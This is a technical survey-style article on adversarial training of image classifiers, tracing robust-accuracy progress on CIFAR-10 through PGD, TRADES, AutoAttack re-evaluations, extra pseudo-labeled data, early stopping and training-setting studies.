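# Progress and projected limits of adversarial training on CIFAR and ImageNet

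## What robust accuracy measures and how it is scored

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Since 2013 researchers have known that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a picture's pixels can make a classifier fail. A picture changed this way is called an adversarial example. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the best-known case, in which a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda makes the classifier label it a gibbon. Ordinary training, which uses unmodified images, gives no protection. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this problem, lists an ordinarily trained network that correctly classifies 94.78% of normal test images but 0.0% of attacked ones.

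Adversarial training is the defense that has held up best. The network trains on worst-case versions of its training images, regenerated at each step against its current weights. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the trained model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the strongest attack anyone has tried within a fixed limit on how much the image can change. On CIFAR-10, the most studied benchmark, robust accuracy rose from 44% for a model published in 2017 to about 74% for one published in 2024, which still ranked first in spring 2026.

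### The datasets and the size of the change

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images instead of 5,000. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Its photographs vary in size, and most models shrink and crop them to about 224 by 224 pixels. Because attacks are slow to run, RobustBench scores ImageNet models on a fixed random sample of 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images.

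Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. The usual perturbation budget on CIFAR, written ε (epsilon), is 8/255, which means the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each number separately, so the attacker may change all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image at once. The usual budget on ImageNet is half as large, 4/255.

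A limit on the largest single change is a limit in the L-infinity norm. The L2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change, and its usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with pixel values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Within that limit, an attacker can change every number equally by up to about 2.3 levels, or change one number alone by up to half its range. Changing every number by 8 levels gives an L2 length of about 1.74, well over the L2 limit, so scores under the two norms can't be compared directly. The L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, appears less often in this literature.

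The budget is part of the threat model, the description of what the attacker knows and may do. *RobustBench*, the paper by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues that introduced the leaderboard, assumes a "white-box" attacker who knows the model completely, including its weights. An attack succeeds if it makes the model predict any wrong class. The budgets come from earlier literature and are meant to be small enough that the correct label stays the same. Real attackers might not work under such limits.

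### The attack problem and the training objective

Write x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the change, and f with weights θ for the network. The loss L is a number that grows as the network puts less confidence in the correct label. The attacker wants the permitted change that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed this problem inside the training problem:

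$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

The attacker computes the inner maximum, the trainer computes the outer minimum, and E is an average over the data. In practice, the training program alternates between the two. It attacks a batch of images with the weights held fixed, then makes one normal weight update on the attacked images with their original labels.

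For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta_t),\, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size. The gradient ∇ gives, for each number in the image, the direction that raises the loss, and PGD keeps only its sign, so every number with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. The projection Π then pulls any number that has gone too far back to the edge of the budget. A second limit keeps every value between 0 and 255. With a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2, one step on three color values might go like this:

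| | Value A | Value B | Value C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 120 | 200 | 3 |
| Attacked image so far | 127 | 197 | 1 |
| Sign of the gradient | + | + | − |
| After a step of 2 | 129 | 199 | −1 |
| After projection | 128 | 199 | 0 |

Value A exceeds its upper limit of 128, so it is reduced to 128. Value B is within its bounds, so it keeps its value after the step. Value C is within 8 levels of its original, but it is below 0, the minimum for a pixel, so it is raised to 0.

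During training, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from a random point inside the budget and took seven steps of 2 levels. To support trusting such a simple search, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images. The runs ended at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but granted that isolated, stronger attacks could exist.

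Many later models use a different loss. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed TRADES, which separates the two goals:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),\, y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x'))\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalizes any difference between the network's output on an image x and its output on the attacked version x′. This second term does not use the correct label, so it can also be computed on unlabeled images. The weight β, which the original paper writes as 1/λ, sets the balance between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. A model's robust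 accuracy therefore means little without its clean accuracy.

### Why the score is an upper estimate

An image counts as truly robust only if no permitted change fools the model. Each number in a CIFAR image can take up to 17 values within the budget, so a single image has up to about 10^3780 permitted versions, too many to check one by one. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

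Testers estimate robust accuracy by running an attack and counting the images the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled on that image, because testers can check the adversarial example, but a failed attack doesn't prove the model is robust there, since a better search might have succeeded. Testers keep the worst result for each image, so a new attack can lower a model's score but never raise it.

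The 2017 results already show that stronger attacks lower the measured accuracy of the same network. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. It scored 56.1% against a single gradient step of the full 8 levels, 50.0% against seven PGD steps, and 45.8% against twenty. RobustBench now lists their released model at 44.04%.

Some defenses make the overestimate far worse through gradient masking, which hides useful gradients from the attack without removing the adversarial examples. Extreme confidence alone can cause this, because it makes the usual loss, cross-entropy, so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this by dividing a published model's output scores by a constant.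 This changed none of the model's predictions, but PGD then found many more adversarial examples.

Mathematical certificates can provide a lower bound on robust accuracy. One model on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a score under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For most models the provable bound is far too low to be informative, and nobody knows how much a perfect attack would lower the score.

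### AutoAttack

PGD has settings that someone must choose, above all the step size, and a poor choice flatters the defense. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take that choice away from the tester. It is a fixed set of four attacks:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a step size that adjusts itself. It starts with steps of twice the budget, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point found so far.
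- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search on another loss, the difference of logits ratio, which stays the same when all the network's output scores are multiplied by a constant. This defeats the masking by overconfidence described above. It aims in turn at nine wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that carries the image into another class, again for nine classes, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
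- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and observes only the output scores.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and colleagues show the start of such a run in their software documentation, using 50 CIFAR-10 images, of which the model classified 46 correctly before any attack. A simple PGD attack left 29 correctly classified, APGD-CE left 27, and an APGD search on the logits-ratio loss then broke one more.

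Using several different attacks matters most when one of them fails outright. On one network in Croce and Hein's tests, APGD-CE left an accuracy of 89.48%, while targeted APGD-DLR left 0%. On another, FAB fooled the model on no images, while Square Attack cut its accuracy to 20.44%. Combining attacks still helped slightly on Mądry and colleagues' model, where the best single attack left 44.28% and the four together left 44.04%, a difference of 24 test images. AutoAttack has been the standard test since 2020, when it lowered nearly every published score that Croce and Hein checked.

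### RobustBench's rules and columns

A fixed test works only on defenses that it can attack properly, so RobustBench restricts which models it accepts. A model must in general have nonzero gradients with respect to its input, which excludes defenses that round pixel values to a few coarse levels. It must always give the same output for the same input. It also may not run an optimization loop while classifying an image, since computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that such defenses mostly hinder gradient-based attacks without improving robustness much, and that testing them fairly requires an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defense. They concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them if a reliable standard test appears. New entries also need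 a public paper and, normally, the trained weights, so that the maintainers can repeat the evaluation.

The leaderboard shows two robust accuracies for each model. The "AutoAttack" column gives the result of the standard test. The "best known" column, which determines the ranking, gives the lowest result from AutoAttack or any other recorded evaluation. The two usually agree. One exception is a network with a "k-winners-take-all" activation, which AutoAttack scored at 18.50%. A follow-up that mainly repeated Square Attack from 30 random starts lowered this to 7.40%. The first score had looked suspect because Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did much better than the gradient-based attacks. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient-based attacks, and RobustBench flags the entry as potentially unreliable.

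### Reading the top row

In April 2026, the first row of the CIFAR-10 L-infinity table listed a WideResNet-94-16 model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The model had 93.68% standard (clean) accuracy, and both its AutoAttack accuracy and its best known robust accuracy were 73.71%. WideResNet-94-16 is a convolutional network with 94 layers and 16 times the basic width.

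The test set has 10,000 images. The model classifies 9,368 of them correctly without an attack, and 7,371 of those remain correct under attack. Of the 2,629 failures, 632 were wrong from the start and the attack caused the other 1,997, which is about 21% of the model's originally correct answers.

The identical figures in the two robust columns mean that no recorded evaluation has reduced this model's accuracy below its AutoAttack score, but they don't rule out an attack that would. The second-place model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, more than the leader, but ranks lower because a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

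The leaderboard's "extra data" column does not count images drawn from a generative model, so two models marked with a cross, meaning no extra data, may have used very different amounts of training material. The top model has a cross, but a note under the title lists 300 million synthetic training images. Its clean accuracy is only about one point below the 94.78% of the ordinarily trained network on the same leaderboard, while the 2017 model, at 87.14%, was more than seven points below.

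## 2017 to 2019: the first lasting defense and the case for more data

For their CIFAR-10 experiments, Mądry and colleagues used a standard residual network with layers made ten times wider. With ordinary training, it classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly. The adversarially trained version scored 45.8% against twenty PGD steps. The team released the code and invited other researchers to break the model, but years of stronger attacks have lowered its accuracy by less than two percentage points, to the 44.04% listed on RobustBench.

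Mądry and colleagues chose a wide network because the smallest ones they tried could not learn against PGD. Those networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate classifiers. Mądry and colleagues explain that an ordinary classifier only has to put each image on the right side of a boundary, while a robust one has to put the whole box of permitted changes around the image on that side, which takes a more complicated boundary. The number of attack steps also mattered. A network trained against a single large gradient step learned to handle the narrow set of images that such a step produces, and PGD still defeated it.

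### Why this defense lasted

Most defenses from the same period failed quickly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, took the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, as a case study and circumvented seven of the nine. The weakness they exploited was obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that the defense itself causes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three sources of it:

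- The defense contains an operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding.
- The defense randomizes the network or its input, so the gradient changes from one run to the next.
- The defense feeds the network's output back in as input many times. This amounts to a very deep network, in which gradients shrink to nothing or explode.

An attacker who works around the bad gradient can still find adversarial examples.

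Adversarial training adds nothing of this kind. The trained network is an ordinary deterministic one with informative gradients, and it was trained throughout against an attack that follows those gradients. A later attack can still lower its accuracy by searching better, but the small drop in accuracy under attack since 2017 suggests that PGD already succeeded on most of the images where an attack can succeed.

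### TRADES

The next lasting improvement came in January 2019 with TRADES, the loss that penalizes any change in the network's output under attack. Zhang and colleagues derived it by splitting a model's failures in two. Some images the model gets wrong even without an attack, and the share of these is the natural error. Others it gets right until some permitted change flips the answer, and the share of these is the boundary error. The robust error, the share of images on which the model fails under attack, is the sum:

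$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

By RobustBench's figures, the 2017 model has a natural error of 12.9% and a boundary error of 43.1%, while the TRADES model has 15.1% and 31.8%. The penalty therefore worked roughly as intended, reducing boundary error by about 11 points while lowering clean accuracy by about 2. Robust accuracy rose to 53.08%. TRADES also won the final round of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a competition between attacks and defenses.

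The new loss probably doesn't account for all nine points. According to RobustBench, the TRADES model uses a slightly smaller budget, 7.9/255. The 2017 method also improved when Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues retrained it with their own code and a 34-layer network in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019). Under a strong attack called MultiTargeted, their version scored 47.10%, compared with 44.54% for the released 2017 model and 52.58% for TRADES, so TRADES led the retrained version by about 5.5 points.

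### The gap between training and test images

By then, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had already argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that the main obstacle was the size of the training set. They trained a wide residual network with PGD and measured its robust accuracy on both training and test images. Under attack, it correctly classified nearly all training images but only 47% of test images, a gap of about 50 points. They noted that 47% was still the best published result on CIFAR-10. The same network scored about 87% on clean test images.

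So the network was large enough to fit the attacked training images, and the optimization worked, but its robustness didn't carry over to new images. Schmidt and colleagues also trained on subsets of different sizes from Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a dataset of photographed digits with more than 600,000 training images. Clean accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did.

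### The Gaussian model

To show that such a gap can arise from the data alone, Schmidt and colleagues analyzed a problem simple enough for proofs. An "image" is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An unknown vector θ* of length √d describes the classes, so a typical entry of θ* has a size of about 1. The image is this vector, with its sign flipped for class −1, plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every entry:

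$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta^*\|_2 = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \le c\, d^{1/4}$$

The noise may grow with the dimension, so for large d a single entry carries almost no information about the class. The learner takes n labeled examples, flips the sign of those from class −1, and averages them into a weight vector. It then classifies a new image by the sign of the weighted sum of its entries.

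For ordinary classification, one example is enough to build a classifier that, with high probability, has an error rate of at most 1%. The example is very noisy, but the weak evidence from all d entries adds up while most of the noise cancels.

An attacker with budget ε ruins this. The best attack moves every entry by ε against the sign of its weight, which shifts the weighted sum by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. When the weights come from one example they are mostly noise, and a weight that is pure noise gives the attacker as much leverage as a meaningful one. Averaging more examples shrinks the noise and takes that leverage away. For budgets up to 1/4, and apart from very small ones, Schmidt and colleagues show that the number of examples needed for robust classification lies between two bounds:

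$$c_1\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

The upper bound is the number of training examples at which the averaging classifier reaches 1% robust error. The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, however much computation it uses. With fewer examples than the lower bound, and the noise at the top of its allowed range, the expected robust error is almost 1/2, about as bad as always giving the same answer.

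The proof of the lower bound uses an attack that pushes the two classes together. The attacker computes the best estimate of θ* from the n examples, subtracts it from every image of class +1, and adds it to every image of class −1. Given only those n examples, both classes now appear to have the same distribution, centered on zero, so no classifier learned from those examples can separate them. The attack is allowed as long as no entry of the estimate exceeds ε. When the examples are few and noisy, the estimate meets this condition because all its entries stay close to zero.

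For a CIFAR image, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. Take ε = 1/4, a quarter of the size of a typical entry of θ*. With the constant that Schmidt and colleagues prove, the number of examples that suffices for robust learning is

$$n = 64\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d} = 64 \times \tfrac{1}{16} \times 55.4 \approx 222,$$

against one for ordinary learning. This number is easy to over-read. It is a guarantee, and a loose one. At the low noise level that the formula assumes, a more exact bound in the same paper already holds with a single example. The lower bound, with its proven constants, comes out below one example at this dimension. The theorem therefore doesn't establish any gap for images of CIFAR's size. What it establishes is a growth rate: when the dimension quadruples, the sufficient number of examples doubles, while ordinary learning still needs only one.

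### What the model leaves out

Real images differ from the model's two round clouds of noise. Neighboring pixels depend on each other, CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and no linear classifier does well on it. Schmidt and colleagues mention two other reasons the lower bound might not apply to real images. The noise might be much smaller than the model allows, and the bound concerns algorithms that must work for most possible vectors θ*, whereas the layers of a convolutional network already encode some knowledge of images.

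They also describe a case in which the gap disappears. If every entry is +1 or −1, a classifier can first round each entry to the nearer of the two, which undoes any change smaller than 1. One training example is then enough for robust learning too. A rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

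The model also lacks the conflict between clean and robust accuracy that TRADES balances. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that any sufficiently accurate classifier in this setting is automatically robust. All this makes the theorem weak evidence about CIFAR-10. The 50-point gap is better evidence, but overfitting can have remedies other than more data, such as stopping training early. The direct test is to train on more images and measure robust accuracy.

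### More data from ImageNet

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) took the extra images from another dataset, training a network adversarially first on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10. They reported a gain of about 10 points over the previous best robust accuracy. RobustBench lists the model at 87.11% clean accuracy and 54.92% robust accuracy, which is 11 points above the 2017 model but only 2 above TRADES, which appeared in the same month.

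The result is consistent with the data hypothesis but does not isolate the effect of more images. ImageNet adds over a million images, but it also adds human labels for all of them, and its classes differ from CIFAR-10's.

### Pseudo-labeled photographs

Labels are the expensive part of a dataset, and in May 2019 two teams independently proposed training on images without human labels. Robustness largely requires a classifier's predictions to stay the same when an image changes slightly, and the TRADES penalty for unstable predictions needs no labels. Ordinary classifiers were also about 96% accurate on CIFAR-10 by then, so they could supply labels that were nearly always right.

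Carmon and colleagues proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 in the ordinary way on the 50,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images. It reached 96.0% clean accuracy and had no robustness.
2. They ran this network on 500,000 extra images and recorded its prediction for each one as a pseudo-label.
3. They trained a new network of the same design on all 550,000 images with the TRADES loss, treating the pseudo-labels as if they were true. Each batch held 128 original and 128 extra images, so an extra image counted a tenth as much as an original one.

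They first proved that the idea works in the Gaussian model. Once the learner has enough labeled examples for ordinary classification, the additional examples it needs for robustness can be unlabeled. The number of unlabeled examples needed is only a constant factor larger than the number of labeled examples that robust learning would take without them.

The 500,000 images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered by entering keywords into image search engines and shrinking the results to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labeled subset of this collection. Most of the other images show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the keywords are a poor guide to the content. Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to sort images into the ten classes or an eleventh, "none of these", which they represented with a million random images with unrelated keywords. They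 removed everything that closely resembled a CIFAR-10 test image, which left about 65.8 million candidates, and kept the 50,000 that the network assigned most confidently to each class. Many of the images selected as frogs or deer showed neither animal, but the team left them in because extra data in other applications would contain such errors too.

The new model scored 62.5% under a PGD attack that the team had tuned against it, and RobustBench now lists it at 59.53%, 6.5 points above TRADES. With the extra images, clean accuracy also rose, from 84.92% to 89.69%.

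### What the controls show

Carmon and colleagues trained the same kind of network in several other ways and ran the same attack on each:

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | TRADES loss, settings as in the main experiment | 84.8% | 47.5% |
| CIFAR-10 only, with random patches blanked out | same | 85.8% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10 only | TRADES loss, original TRADES settings, best checkpoint kept | 84.5% | 54.1% |
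| CIFAR-10 and 500,000 extra | stability penalty on the extra images, no pseudo-labels | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| CIFAR-10 and 500,000 extra | TRADES loss with pseudo-labels | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-10 and 500,000 extra | ordinary training with pseudo-labels | 96.4% | 0% |

The last row shows that more images alone don't make a network robust. The extra data added about 8 points of robust accuracy over the third row, where the team kept the version of the network that performed best during training. That comparison is fairer than the one with the first row, where the gain is 15 points partly because the network without extra images overfitted and its robust accuracy fell late in training. Altering the same 50,000 photographs helped less than adding new ones. Blanking out patches helped a little, and AutoAugment, a stronger set of image alterations, didn't help at all (47.4%).

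The fourth row is more surprising. A pure stability penalty on the extra images fell 6 points short, though it should have done nearly as well if stability needs no labels. Carmon and colleagues suggest that the pseudo-labels are accurate enough to be a useful training signal themselves. A robust network's own predictions may also be poor training targets because its clean accuracy is lower.

They separately tested how much errors in the pseudo-labels reduced robust accuracy. SVHN has a core training set of 73,000 images and another 531,000 labeled images, whose labels they could hide. At a budget of 4/255, training on the core set alone gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra images raised this to 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with true labels, so nearly all of the benefit came from the images rather than their true labels.

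Adding more images had diminishing returns on CIFAR-10, where 100,000 extra images gave about half the gain of 500,000. The team warns that the best training settings change with the amount of data, which makes this trend less clear. Not all the extra images had to be relevant, since a set in which half were random pictures from the collection still gave a noticeable gain.

### A second team, with a smaller gain

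Uesato and colleagues, using a different test, also found that extra images improve robustness almost as much without their true labels. They kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and hid those of 32,000 others. Training on the 4,000 alone gave 32.5% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Adding the 32,000 with pseudo-labels and a stability penalty raised this to 54.1%, and using the true labels instead gave 55.5%. In another experiment, they mislabeled half of the extra images at random, and robust accuracy fell by less than 10 points. They argue that the network mainly learns from these images to keep its prediction constant when an image changes slightly, which it can learn even from an image with the wrong label.

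Their attempt at a record, which also used photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, supports the data hypothesis less strongly. With a 34-layer network, 200,000 extra images raised accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack from TRADES's 52.58% to 53.35%. Their best result, 56.30%, came from a 106-layer network. RobustBench lists it at 56.03%, apparently under the wrong architecture, since the entry is labeled WideResNet-28-10 but has the clean accuracy of the 106-layer model. They report no 106-layer network trained without the extra images, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the data.

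With 500,000 extra images, the same number Carmon and colleagues used successfully, the accuracy of Uesato and colleagues' 34-layer network fell to 48.99% under attack and 78.34% on clean images. Uesato's team blames images that don't belong to any of the ten classes. Their filter kept images whose search keyword matched a class name and ranked them with a network that could only choose among the ten classes, so it couldn't identify images that belonged to none of them. This could explain much of the difference between the two teams' results, but they also used different losses, so the comparison doesn't show how much the irrelevant images mattered.

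## 2020: one standard attack re-scores the field, and the training recipe is tested piece by piece

Until 2020, most researchers who proposed a defense also chose and tuned the attacks used to measure its robust accuracy. Croce and Hein ran one fixed test, AutoAttack, on more than 50 models from 35 recent papers. Of the 49 models that always give the same output for the same image, 48 scored lower than their papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. The exception scored 52.84%, against the 52.81% its paper had reported under a 200-step PGD attack with 180 restarts.

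Another nine evaluations covered defenses with a random component. For these, the attack averaged 20 gradients at each step to partly cancel out the randomness. All nine scores fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

### Claimed scores and AutoAttack scores

The drops changed the ranking of the defenses. Among the five highest scores that papers had claimed on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, only Carmon and colleagues' model, trained with pseudo-labeled photographs, stayed near its claim. The other four belonged to three variants of adversarial training, called adversarial interpolation, feature scattering and bilateral adversarial training (in two versions). All four fell below the 44.04% of the 2017 model. The table shows one version of each variant, Carmon and colleagues' model, and a defense that restricts the network's internal features:

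| Defense | Clean accuracy | Claimed robust accuracy | APGD-CE alone | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 64.42% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 58.6% | 59.09% | 29.35% |
| Restricted internal features | 89.16% | 32.32% | 8.16% | 0.28% |
| Pseudo-labeled photographs | 89.69% | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.53% |

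The fourth column helps explain why the top three claims had not been refuted earlier. APGD-CE, which uses the cross-entropy loss, gave slightly higher accuracy than the papers had reported, so even a careful tester who used only that loss would have confirmed the claims. Most of the drop in accuracy came from attacks that target each wrong class in turn. On the feature-scattering model, accuracy under an attack on the logits-ratio loss was 48.96% when any wrong class counted as a success and 37.29% when the attack targeted the classes one by one.

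The robust accuracy of three CIFAR-10 defenses fell from 32.32% to 0.28%, from 15.5% to 0.26%, and from 31.4% to 0.00%. That of a defense for the digit dataset MNIST fell from 64.25% to 0.00%. RobustBench also lists two CIFAR-10 defenses from later in 2020 at 1.35% and 0.00%.

Of the 27 other CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested under the L-infinity norm, 17 scored below the 2017 model. Some of the 17 give up robustness for faster training or use much smaller networks, so not all were failed attempts at a record. Still, three years of papers had produced far less progress than their reported scores suggested. The best remaining models all used some form of adversarial training, and the clearest improvement came from extra training data.

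### Stopping training early

AutoAttack confirmed that TRADES was about nine points more robust than the 2017 model. But testing finished networks can't separate the effect of a new loss from the effects of other training choices, such as when to stop training.

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the 2017 experiment and tracked robust accuracy on the test images throughout training. They trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, and divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first reduction, the network reached 56.8% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. By the end of training, this accuracy had fallen to 48.6%, although accuracy on attacked training images had kept rising. Clean test accuracy rose by half a point over the same period,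 so it did not reveal the decline in robust accuracy.

Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. It seldom happens in ordinary training, and people usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can. In adversarial training, it appeared on every dataset the team tried. Robust accuracy fell by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet it fell from a best of 37.3% to 14.5% when they continued training a released model.

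The remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network from the peak. With it, plain PGD training of a WideResNet-28-10 reached 57.7% accuracy under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, compared with the 56.6% TRADES had reported. TRADES had also depended on early stopping. Its published code ended training one epoch after the first reduction in learning rate, and when Rice and colleagues ran it on the longer 2017 schedule, its accuracy under their own PGD attack ended at 49.4%. Earlier work had therefore compared a new loss with early stopping to an old loss without it.

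Under AutoAttack, the early-stopped PGD model scores 53.42% and the TRADES model 53.08%. The PGD model is a WideResNet-34-20, twice as wide as the TRADES network, which weakens the evidence that the two methods are equally effective.

Using the test images to choose when to stop training is also a mild form of cheating. Rice and colleagues checked how much it mattered by setting aside 1,000 training images and using those to choose instead. A smaller network, a ResNet-18, then reached 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% when they chose with the test images.

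They also tried the usual remedies for overfitting on the ResNet-18, this time training to the end. Blanking out patches of the images gave 51.2%, blending pairs of images gave 50.9%, and the best penalty on large weights gave 47.0%. None matched early stopping, and only additional images clearly improved on it. With both early stopping and 500,000 pseudo-labeled photographs, the network reached 59.8%. This fits the view that robust overfitting comes from a shortage of data, as does a later result from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), where early stopping made little difference once training used 20 million generated images.

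### Weight decay and other settings

Early stopping explained only part of the improvement over the 2017 PGD network, since Rice and colleagues' network did better even when they trained it to the end. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) looked for the rest of the explanation in the training code. They found that settings varied widely across 21 published methods, with training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs and batches of 32 to 256 images. They then trained networks with plain PGD, changing one setting at a time and keeping the best version from each run.

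The largest surprise was weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every update to keep them from growing. Published methods used one of three values, which look almost interchangeable. On a WideResNet-34-10 they gave these results:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
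| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Mądry and colleagues and the TRADES team had used a weight decay of 0.0002, and Rice and colleagues had used 0.0005. The higher value alone raises accuracy under AutoAttack by about 3.5 points, more than many papers claimed for a new method, and hardly affects clean accuracy. With low weight decay, the network learns faster but begins to overfit sooner. Overfitting is only part of the explanation, because 0.0005 still gave the most robust network when Pang and colleagues reduced the learning rate before overfitting set in.

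Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 images had almost as large an effect, lowering accuracy under ten-step PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%, but mostly because the learning rate was left unchanged. Multiplying the learning rate by four as well brought accuracy back to 55.49%. Switching from the usual optimizer, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, to Adam lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.7 points. Label smoothing, which trains the model toward slightly less than full confidence in the correct label, raised it by up to 0.8 points. Gradually raising the learning rate or the perturbation budget at the start of training made almost no difference.

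Several methods stop the training attack early on some images, which makes the training examples easier. In Pang and colleagues' test, this raised clean accuracy from 86.07% to 88.29%, but it reduced robustness more than PGD indicated. Accuracy fell by only half a point under ten-step PGD and by two points under AutoAttack.

They then retrained TRADES with the higher weight decay. On a WideResNet-34-20, its AutoAttack score rose from 50.59% to 54.39%, higher than any model trained without extra data then on the AutoAttack leaderboard. With matching settings, TRADES beat plain PGD training by 1.0 to 1.9 points in their tables, depending on the network and one other setting. So the TRADES loss helps, but by much less than the nine-point gap between the original models.

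### Perturbing the weights as well

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, attacked overfitting more directly. They noticed that the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images grows as the loss becomes more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Their method trains the network to withstand such changes. If v is a change to the weights θ, and the index l marks one layer, the objective becomes

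$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|\theta_l\|} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_{\theta+v}(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

For each batch, the program first attacks the images as usual. It then moves the weights slightly in the direction that most raises the loss on the whole batch, computes the normal update at that point, and undoes the move. The constant γ limits each layer's move in proportion to the size of that layer's weights.

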